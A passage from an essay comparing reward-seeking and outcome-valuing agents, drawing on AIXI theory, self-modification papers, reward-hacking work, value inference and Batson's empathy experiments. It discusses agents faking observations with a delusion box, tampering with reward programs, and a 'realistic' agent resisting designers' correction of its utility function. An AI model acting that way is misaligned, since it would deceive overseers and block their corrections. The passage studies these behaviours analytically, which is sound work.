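We therefore can't predict whether an agent will protect itself just from knowing that it wants reward. We also need to know how its rewards compare with the value it gives to dying. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this comparison for safety, by building an AI that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to die would be difficult.

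What an agent believes about death can change as well, even if its values don't. AIXI can learn from every danger it survives but never from the one that kills it. Imagine that it starts out thinking it equally likely that the world is safe and that each step carries a 10% risk of death. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of

0.9²⁰ / (0.9²⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.11.

The agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives in a risky world, its estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes approaches zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided. An agent like this could die attempting a rescue without sacrificing itself in the sense used here, because it would not have expected to be worse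 off.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the missing probability can be interpreted as ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as death. In their example, an agent has two actions. One pays 1 at every step. The other pays 2, but each use has an even chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. The first payment is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, while always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so an agent that treats the missing probability as death chooses the safe action.

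An agent that interprets the gap as ignorance might instead assume the worst continuation that its rewards allow. The lowest reward in this world is 1, so the risky action now yields 2 if the interaction would have continued and 1 if it would not. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the action worth more than 2/3. Its expected value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, which is better than playing safe. Two agents with the same probabilities and rewards can therefore take opposite actions because they interpret stopping differently.

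Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to utility functions that don't depend on rewards. Their version can assign any utility to a history that ends, so it could rank a short life in which five strangers survive above a long one in which they die. This doesn't seem to be enough to define a direct-value agent, because a history still contains only actions and observations, and an agent with a delusion box can make its observations show anything.

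### Valuing the world through a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes calculating an agent's utility in two stages. The agent first uses its whole history to work out a model of the world, including how its own actions affect what it sees. It then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He wants them to be well, and he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, though he can't see them. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

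One of his two worked examples is a world with a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch keeps its setting for four steps, then takes a new setting at random. At each step the agent bets on the next setting, and its utility is 1 if the bet matches the switch in its model. If it watches the switch, it wins three of every four bets for certain and the fourth half the time, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It could use a delusion box to make the switch appear to be in any position, but in its model this would change only what it observes, not the switch. It would no longer see the real setting and would win only half its bets, so it doesn't use the box.

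A lifesaving agent could work in the same way, with a utility function that counts the living strangers in its model. Faking the video wouldn't raise that count, and it would make it harder for the agent to see where to throw the rope. The agent can also prefer an action that ends its own observations, since its model can predict that five people will reach the shore while it sinks to the bottom of the lake. Soares's stamp collector, which acts on predictions about its inventory, has the same design.

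This solution has several gaps. In Hibbard's examples, the agent refuses the box because it needs to keep observing a world that changes at random. He notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. It would then have no reason to avoid the box or to use it. The designer also has to describe "stranger" and "alive" before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the descriptions match something in it. The model also has to be accurate. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

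### Judging the future by present or future values

An agent that refuses to fake its observations might still change what it values. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

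Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it currently averages 0.5 per step, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a constant 1 for ever adds up to 10. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would average only 0.1 by its original standard. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent, which would reason as follows:

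- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Making the change is worth 10 and leaving things alone is worth 5, so it types the command.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but doesn't realise that the change would affect how it plays. Both options look worth 5, so it may type the command by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how it would play afterwards. The change is worth 1 and leaving things alone is worth 5, so it refuses.

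Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. Hibbard had already shown that an agent like the realistic one would keep its utility function if it modified itself only for a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that even if the realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, any changes it makes to itself leave its later actions just as good by its original standard.

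The good Samaritan reasoned like the realistic agent, since she judged both lives by what she cared about when she chose between them. Hibbard similarly says he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because he values his health and his wife now, and expects that addiction would stop him valuing them. The lifetime agent that removed its capacity for guilt was closer to the hedonistic type, because it cared only about how it would feel afterwards.

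After changing its utility function, the hedonistic chess player no longer cares about chess. It may care only about staying switched on, like the survival agent, or it may not mind being switched off. Everitt and colleagues don't settle which conditions lead to each outcome. The realistic agent, by contrast, resists even when its designers try to correct a wrong utility function, because by its present standard the correction would make things worse. If it would die rather than stop caring about strangers, it would hold on to a mistaken value just as firmly.

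An agent that keeps its values can still fake its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the chess player tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. An agent whose unchanging goal is to receive high rewards has a strong reason to do this. To stop an agent from both faking its inputs and changing its values, a designer would have to define utility in terms of the world and make the agent judge the future by its present values.

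### From the equations to built systems

Nobody can build these agents exactly as described, because no computer can carry out AIXI's calculations. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently. AIXI also treats itself as outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't think the game is running his brain. Ring and Orseau correct this only in part, because they put the agent's program in the world but not the computer that runs it. Newer versions of AIXI can reason about worlds that contain agents like themselves, but the best-developed version still assumes unlimited computing power.

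Some of these results are more firmly established than others. Martin and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues prove theorems, while Ring and Orseau describe theirs as "statements" with "arguments", and Hibbard relies mainly on two small examples. Proof doesn't always add much. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. They also assume that the agent already knows what each modification would do to it. All of this work establishes only whether an agent will use the box, given what it values and that it plans well. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model seeks reward.

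Engineers have, however, trained small agents on a principle similar to the realistic agent's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a check to an ordinary learning program. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program makes two copies of itself and trains only one of them with that experience. It scores the behaviour of both copies by its current estimate of what is valuable, and learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

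They tested this on four simple grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to collect reward without doing the intended job. In one world, flipping a switch changes the reward for delivering a rock from −1 to +10, although the designer still wants diamonds. The ordinary learners exploited these loopholes, while those with the check mostly avoided them and did about as well as learners trained on the true objective.

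Another of the worlds contains something much like a delusion box. The agent's job is to water tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Here the check worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes, as we would expect from Hibbard's argument. The agents also needed some early experience without loopholes. Otherwise they did no better than the ordinary learners, because they had no sound values to protect. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing program that learned to circle, collecting bonuses, and never finished the course. If an agent had already learned to value the bonuses, the check would not stop it from circling.

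## How far behaviour fixes what an agent values

An idealised agent has a utility function that somebody wrote down, but an observer has to infer the values of a person, an animal or a trained model from behaviour. The most behavioural evidence an observer could have is the system's whole policy, including what it would do after histories that never occur, and many different motives would still fit it.

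### A goal for every system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives Dennett's intentional stance a mathematical form. A theorist who knows a system's policy invents a world for the system to act in, which need not resemble the real one. The system receives observations in response to its actions, and at any step a success may also occur, which the system cannot see. If no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success in this world, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it lives there and wanting the success.

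They find that every system fits at least one such description. Take a doorbell that at each step either receives a press or doesn't, and then either rings or stays silent. It rings after a press and at no other time. We can invent a goal for it as follows:

- A fair coin decides whether each step brings a press.
- As long as the bell has always rung after a press and never otherwise, each step has a 1/2 chance of success.
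- After one mistake, success becomes impossible for ever.

A bell that never makes a mistake is certain to succeed eventually. A bell that makes its first mistake at the third step has two chances to succeed, so its probability of success is 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. Any policy that might ever make a mistake scores less than 1, so the doorbell's own policy is the only optimal one. We can therefore say that the doorbell wants success and believes that one wrong ring would end its chances of success.

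The recipe would also work for a faulty bell that rings only when nobody presses it. It fails only for systems that act at random. Suppose a bell rings 70% of the time whatever happens. If its chance of success is *r* after ringing and *s* after staying silent, its overall chance is 0.7*r* + 0.3*s*, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. The bell's policy can be optimal only if *r* and *s* are equal, and then a bell that always rang would do equally well. The random policy is optimal for a goal that the bell cannot affect, but so is every other policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper, proves that a policy is the unique optimum for some goal if and only if it is deterministic.

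Random behaviour doesn't prove that a system has no goal, because a system with limited memory may do best by acting at random. Suppose that to get home, a driver has to take the second of two identical motorway exits, but he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he drives past both. His best policy is to exit with probability 1/2 at each one, which gets him home with probability 1/4.

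Since even a doorbell "has a goal" in this sense, saying that something has one rules out nothing. We also cannot use the doorbell's invented goal to predict when it will ring, because we had to know its policy to write the goal. McGregor and colleagues concede that they have no way to mark some descriptions as more natural than others, and they doubt that contrived ones will often be useful. Yudkowsky's criterion excludes the doorbell, because the doorbell's goal takes longer to state than the rule "ring when pressed".

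The theorist also has to attribute goals and beliefs together, and different pairs can explain the same act. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may want his comrades to live and believe that his body will shield them. He would do the same if he wanted them dead and believed that his weight would make the explosion worse. Looking inside the system narrows the choice somewhat. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require each internal state to stand for a belief, and each change of state to match a revision of that belief under probability theory. But they still let the system be wrong about the world. Even a machine with no outputs can satisfy their rules for attributing beliefs if its internal states are interpreted as influencing an imaginary world.

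### Different rewards, the same choices

Suppose the observer knows what the system believes, and knows that it plans perfectly. Its behaviour still fits many reward functions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing, for example. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious family in 1999. They proved that a designer can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

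to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* without changing which policies are best. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number.

A lifeguard robot with three states shows how odd the new rewards can look. The robot is on the shore, is in the water, or has brought a stranger to safety, which ends the task. Its original reward is 1 for the rescue and 0 for anything else. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 5 in the water and 0 in the other two states.

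| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the shore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the water | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Tread water | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Return to the shore | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Rescue the stranger | 1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The original and new rewards rank the robot's options from each state in the same order, although the last column alone makes it look as if the robot likes jumping into lakes and dislikes saving people. From the shore, entering the water and then rescuing the stranger is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the new ones. Once the robot is in the water, the value of an immediate rescue falls from 1 to −4, and that of treading water for ever falls from 0 to −5. Every option from the same state changes by the same amount because the bonus for reaching a state cancels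 the later penalty for leaving it.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that adding rewards of any other form changes the best policy in some environment. If the designer gave the robot a reward of 0.5 for every step it spent treading water, doing so forever would be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and the robot would leave the stranger to drown. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in game-playing programs. Games often give rewards only after long sequences of moves, so designers add rewards for exploring, and some agents then pursue them instead of playing the game properly.

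Even the lifeguard's two reward functions can lead to different choices if someone treats the end of the task carelessly. Suppose the robot can choose to be switched off as soon as it is in the water. Under the original rewards, this is worth 0, so it prefers the rescue. Under the new ones, it keeps the 4.5 for entering the water and avoids the deduction of 5 for leaving, so it prefers to be switched off. The theorem still holds if we treat "off" as another state with a Φ of 0, since the robot then loses 5 for moving there too. An observer who never saw the robot face this choice could not know whether its reward function included the deduction for switching off.

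### Telling goals from mistakes

People do not plan perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what she values, and the *planner* p turns those values into behaviour, with all her biases and errors. Together they produce her policy π:

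p(R) = π.

An observer who knows π and has to find both p and R is in the position of someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten. Consider a woman who enrols in the two-year training for the rescue and drops out after a month. Her policy fits all of these explanations:

- She values the strangers' lives but has a weak will.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever her values are.
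- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the strangers to die, and her planner has a weak will and also mistakes every value for its opposite.

Watching her for longer would not help, since each explanation yields the same policy and so predicts the same action in every situation.

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of p and R. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits. An explanation that combines a reward of 1 for whatever that program does with a planner that always picks the highest reward might take 1,050 bits. No explanation can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because any program that produces p and R becomes a program for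 the policy once a short instruction to run p on R is added. The explanation about weak will might take 1,300 bits, since it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Reversing both her values and her planner would add only a few more bits.

So preferring simpler explanations favours the contrived ones, and it barely helps us tell a woman who wants the strangers to live from one who wants them dead. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their own minds. If the realistic explanation is longer, a judgement about someone's mistakes contains information that is not in her behaviour.

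Soares says the counter hypothesis about the stamp collector should be penalized for being more complicated. If the extra step of predicting the counter takes 10 bits to describe, a common way of weighing simplicity makes the hypothesis 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times less probable before any test. That is a fair argument against a mechanism with an extra part, but a robot that learned what raises its counter without ever representing stamps might be simpler than a stamp collector.

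The argument doesn't work against micro-stampyness, because a reward of 1 for whatever the robot does has no extra mechanism to penalise. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, that reward is part of one of the simplest explanations available. Soares's other objection, that the philosophers explain choice by appealing to choice, does work here.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires what they call *normative assumptions* about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, we assume that the woman who dropped out did not secretly want the strangers to die. We are almost certainly right, but her behaviour alone does not show it.

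### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test than whether some goal fits a system's behaviour. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

We can test a thermostat by rewiring the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They judge most programs trained by trial and error similarly, because the training process adapts to changes in what actions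 do but the finished policy doesn't.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

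and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the researchers make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. The figures change places, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice chooses left. It also switches if the researchers leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left. A toy mouse that always rolled right would have behaved identically until then.

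The same method can separate what the mouse values from what it uses as a means. This time, the experiment makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Applied to self-sacrifice, this gives a general way to construct the offers that separated the three agents. Suppose a rescuer can save five strangers by pulling one of two levers, and normally feels satisfied if they live. We arrange for her to feel equally satisfied whether they live or die, and make sure she knows this. Then we switch which lever saves them. If she switches levers too, she values the strangers' lives for their own sake. If she no longer cares which lever she pulls, she valued their lives as a means to her satisfaction.

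The values attributed to an agent depend on what the researchers thought to include in their model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model omits what an agent ultimately values, their procedure will conclude that the agent values whatever leads directly to it. For example, a researcher who left out a rescuer's satisfaction would find that the rescuer adapts her behaviour to save lives, and would conclude that she values lives, even if she was only avoiding guilt.

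The proof that the procedure finds the right goals also assumes that agents always choose optimally, which Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume. A weak-willed rescuer might fail to change levers even though she cares about the strangers. The procedure can also merge two agents into one if they share a goal, as a person and a helpful robot might.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure *how far* a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who expects this has an average log-probability of

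0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be given a minus sign in such cases. When the goal is unknown, they test a class of possible goals. If that class included "do exactly what this system does", every deterministic system would get the maximum score, so the result depends on which goals the researchers allow. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems right for the question of whether a system has any goal at all,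 but once an observer has named a goal, it is a matter of fact whether that goal improves predictions.

For language models, poor performance may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

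In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A random pair averages 15 centimetres. If a model can measure well enough to average 16.8 but averages only 16.2, it gains 1.2 centimetres over random out of a possible 1.8, so it scores about 0.67. The researchers estimate its ability by giving it each part of the task separately.

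The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Models often took too few measurements when finding a block's height was only a step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between effort and ability still applies, but the ratio measures only effort towards the goal the researchers set. A low score could come from a careless model or from one pursuing a different goal.

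More recent studies vary the agent's situation as well as counting its successes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in altered environments and on tasks with several goals, and also examines the model's internal representations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how well a system keeps to a goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets a low rating. This test comes closer to addressing Christiano's question about whether a goal belongs to the system or to the person instructing it, but a system that keeps to a goal might be following its original instructions rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

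### What the evidence has to include

Bayes' rule gives an exact condition for behaviour to favour one motive over another. After each action,

new odds = old odds × P(action | motive 1) / P(action | motive 2).

If both motives make an action equally probable, seeing the action doesn't change the odds between them. If a direct-value agent and a guilt-ridden lifetime agent would each carry out every one of a thousand rescues, seeing all thousand would leave us as uncertain as before. Suppose we first remove the rescuer's capacity for guilt. Allowing for mistakes, say that a direct-value agent would still make the rescue 90% of the time and a lifetime agent 10% of the time. A single rescue would then multiply the odds in favour of direct value by nine.

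The evidence must therefore include a situation in which the candidate motives would lead to different behaviour, or a change to the system that would make them do so. The change is needed when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, as those of the woman who dropped out do. Curing her weak will would not tell us whether she wants the strangers to live or has reversed values and a reversed planner, since she would finish the training either way. Replacing her whole planner with a perfect one would tell us, because she would then save the strangers if she valued their lives and let them die if she wanted them dead. Nobody can do that to a person, but an engineer could do it to a chess program that stores its scoring rule separately from its search, and researchers can alter what a language model believes about the consequences of its actions.

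Some differences between reward functions would not show up in any such test. If the lifeguard robot's two reward functions treat being switched off alike, a perfect planner makes the same choices with either, however the lake or the robot's abilities change. Saying that the robot "really" loves jumping into the water and hates rescuing people would then not change what we should expect it to do.

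## Experiments on why people help others

Psychologists can't replace a rescuer's planner, but they can arrange situations in which helping someone and feeling better no longer go together. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) explains the method with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank. He can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Since she no longer needed Frank to get to the concert, her choice shows that she had been attentive to him because she hoped he would take her.

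C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, used this method to test his *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that feeling empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. By empathy he means feeling compassionate, tender or softhearted towards the person, as opposed to feeling alarmed or upset oneself. The link between empathy and helping is fairly secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on altruism cites a preregistered 2018 online study of 680 people that clearly supported it. But a selfish motive could also produce the link. For example, empathy might be unpleasant, and people might help to make it stop.

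### Easy and difficult escape

In an experiment Batson's group published in 1981, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while doing a task. Elaine was an actor. After two trials, she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching to take her place.

To raise or lower empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire on values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers either very like the student's own or very different. To vary how easily students could escape, they told some that they could leave if they refused, and others that refusing meant watching eight more trials.

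If students help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can leave. If empathy makes them want Elaine to be spared, those who feel it should help just as much when they can leave, because leaving does nothing for her. Under both accounts, students with little empathy should leave when they can.

| Group | If helping relieves the helper's discomfort | If empathy produces altruism | Agreed to take the shocks |
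|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Less helping | Less helping | 18% |
| Low empathy, difficult escape | More helping | More helping | 64% |
| High empathy, easy escape | Less helping | More helping | 91% |
| High empathy, difficult escape | More helping | More helping | 82% |

The decisive group is the students with high empathy and an easy escape, and nearly all of them helped. Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one student, while the difference between 18% and 91% is two students helping versus ten. If empathy had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

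Five more experiments varied the ease of escape in other ways and used another kind of need. The pattern held except when the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Then even those with high empathy tended to leave if they could. This suggests that the concern these experiments produced was not very strong, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a direct-value agent will also refuse to help if helping is too unpleasant.

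One objection is that people can keep thinking about someone's suffering after they walk away. To use the encyclopedia article's example, if you left your own mother in grave distress, you probably wouldn't expect to stop feeling troubled. If students with high empathy expected Elaine to stay on their minds, they had a selfish reason to help her even when they could leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need, a mild version of Hutcheson's offer to erase all memory of a suffering friend. Those who felt empathy still tended to help.

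This result is evidence against the view that people help for the same reason as the lifetime-satisfaction agent, which is to avoid feeling bad later. It is much weaker evidence against the view that people resemble the momentary-satisfaction agent. A student who can leave easily and will soon forget expects to feel less bad after refusing, but the act of refusing may still feel terrible.

### Guilt, praise and shared joy

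People might also help because they fear what others will think. Batson and other psychologists tested this in 1986 using notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely student hoping to find a friend. They asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to concentrate objectively on her writing technique, and offered everyone the chance to spend time with her. In one version, Janet and the experimenter would learn if a reader refused, while in the other, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms kept refusals secret from both. Readers who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others in both versions.

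According to the encyclopedia article, many people believe in a God who knows what they do and may punish them for it. Even when envelopes hide their choice from other people, such believers could be helping Janet selfishly, to avoid punishment, particularly if they think God is stricter with people who refuse to help someone they feel for. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with unbelievers, but the Janet experiments did not make that comparison.

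Even with envelopes, people who refuse know that they have refused. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson raise this problem in *Unto Others* (1998). According to Brunero (2002), *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, they argue that a student who could easily have left Elaine may have stayed to avoid guilt. Batson's group had tried to test for guilt by giving people a good excuse not to help. If people help only to avoid blaming themselves, a good enough excuse should serve that purpose as well as helping does.

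In one study, some people had an excuse not to help a young woman because most others had refused. The sign-up sheet showed that either five or two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help. People with little empathy helped less when most others had refused, but people with high empathy helped about as readily either way.

In another study, participants chose between two tasks. Each correct answer on one earned a ticket in a raffle for $30, and each correct answer on the other spared a stranger one electric shock. The researchers told some participants that most people preferred, for example, working with numbers, and made the raffle task the one with numbers. These participants could then choose the raffle and tell themselves that they just liked numbers. Again, the excuse did not make those with high empathy more likely to choose the raffle.

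One version required volunteers to pass a test before they could take the stranger's shocks. The researchers told some of them that most students passed and others that most failed. Someone who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer for the hard test and then not try, since nobody blames a person for failing what most people fail. Participants with little empathy did worse when told the test was hard than when told it was easy, while those with high empathy did better. These scores are stronger evidence than a promise to help, because volunteers who had already offered could still avoid the shocks unnoticed by failing on purpose.

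As Sober and Wilson reply, one can always think of another internal reward, but it has to fit all the earlier results as well. A person who dreads guilt so much that no excuse helps would pass all these tests, and so would the guilt-ridden lifetime agent. Most people do use excuses, so the experiments make that description less likely for most participants, but they cannot rule it out.

Another selfish explanation is that people help because they expect praise or pride. Batson's group told participants that they would be able to save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Some participants then lost the chance to help, and for some the shocks were cancelled by luck. Participants with high empathy cheered up whenever the other person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped. People who wanted the credit should have been disappointed to lose their chance to help.

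In another study, the group measured what participants were thinking about while deciding whether to help an orphaned student who was raising her younger brother and sister. They timed how long each participant took to name the ink colour of words, since people are slower when a word relates to something they are already thinking about. Among participants with high empathy, helping was correlated with slower responses to words such as "needy" and "adopt", but not to "proud" or "guilt".

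But if people cheer up when the other person escapes, they may help in order to share that relief. The psychologists Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed this in 1989 and tested it by telling only some participants that they would learn the outcome. Empathy increased helping in both groups overall, which counts against the proposal, but a check suggested that the attempt to vary empathy had failed. When they instead sorted participants by reported feelings, empathy made no difference among those who would not learn the outcome, as the proposal predicts.

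*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* describes three further experiments. One repeated the comparison between helpers who would hear of the outcome and helpers who would not. In the other two, participants could choose to hear a second interview with a person in need or an interview with someone else. The researchers told them there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that the person in need would be doing better by the second interview. Participants who wanted to share in good news should have been more interested in that interview when the odds were higher. Participants with high empathy were more interested in the person in need than others were, but better odds did not increase their interest.

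### Moods that helping cannot lift

People might also help in order to cheer themselves up. In 1984, Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini tested this with an inert drug. They put people into a sad, happy or neutral mood, told some of them that the drug would keep their mood fixed for a while, and gave everyone a chance to help. Sad people helped more than those in a neutral mood only if they thought their mood could change. Happy people helped more in either case. So at least some sad people appear to help in order to improve their own mood, and the direct-value description would be wrong about them.

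In that study, the researchers induced sadness without evoking sympathy for anyone. In 1987 Cialdini and his co-workers tested empathy as well, and concluded that it leads to helping only because it makes people sad. When participants believed that the drug had made their mood unable to change, empathy no longer increased their helping. In 1988 Schroeder and colleagues also tested empathy in people who believed their mood could not change, but found no support for Cialdini's explanation. Batson and Shaw think the results differed partly because Cialdini's procedure had accidentally distracted participants from the person in need.

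In a simpler test, researchers promise people something enjoyable whether or not they help. Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed support for the mood explanation, though they admitted the evidence was weak. Batson's group ran two similar studies and found that people with high empathy still helped. Both teams were testing their own theories, and Batson and Shaw concede that they "may be the ones who are wrong".

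An experiment by Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder in 1990 seems harder to explain by mood. They encouraged people to empathise with a young woman over one of her two problems. Those people became more willing to help her, but only with that problem. Helping with the other one should have cheered them up just as well.

The mood-fixing drug was inert, so it changed only what people expected to feel. An agent that chooses by expected future satisfaction would respond to it. The momentary agent takes whichever option feels better now. Whatever it believed about the drug, it could still feel better about helping, and would then help. A drug that really fixed mood would come closer to testing the momentary agent, since a person whose mood cannot change has nothing to gain from feeling good about a choice.

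### Whether the helper sees another person

By the late 1990s Batson's best-known critics accepted much of this. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) called it especially impressive that the hypothesis had survived repeated challenges from explanations based on selfish motives. They proposed instead that empathy accompanies a sense of oneness with the other person, and that oneness, rather than empathy, leads people to help. They measured oneness by asking people to choose which pair of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented the relationship, and to rate on a seven-point scale how far they would use the word "we". Once they allowed for oneness, empathy no longer explained who helped.

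Batson's group criticized these methods and ran two experiments of its own, in which empathy again predicted helping. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues replied in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that a proper test should measure all the plausible alternatives to altruism well, remove their effects together, and check whether empathy still predicts helping. This is a higher standard than ruling out one explanation at a time, because a person may help partly from guilt and partly to cheer themselves up.

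The encyclopedia article gives reasons to doubt that the oneness scales measure anything that would make helping selfish. If Sophia saves at 30 so that she will be comfortable at 70, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. A student who chooses two overlapping circles doesn't necessarily believe that she and Elaine are one person in this sense. If she did, she would have no reason to change places with Elaine, since she would expect to receive the shocks either way.

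In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson argues that empathy for strangers has a different origin, as an extension of the tenderness parents feel for their children. If so, it should depend on the stranger's resemblance to a child rather than to oneself. He and his co-workers asked women at his university to read a newspaper article about a student, a child, a dog or a puppy in need of help. The readers felt more empathy for the child and both animals than for the student, who was the most like them, and their empathy for the dog is unlikely to have come from confusing themselves with it.

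### Giving for the total and giving for the glow

Economists separate the two motives with money. Around 1990, James Andreoni proposed that a donor's utility depends on three quantities:

U(x, G, g),

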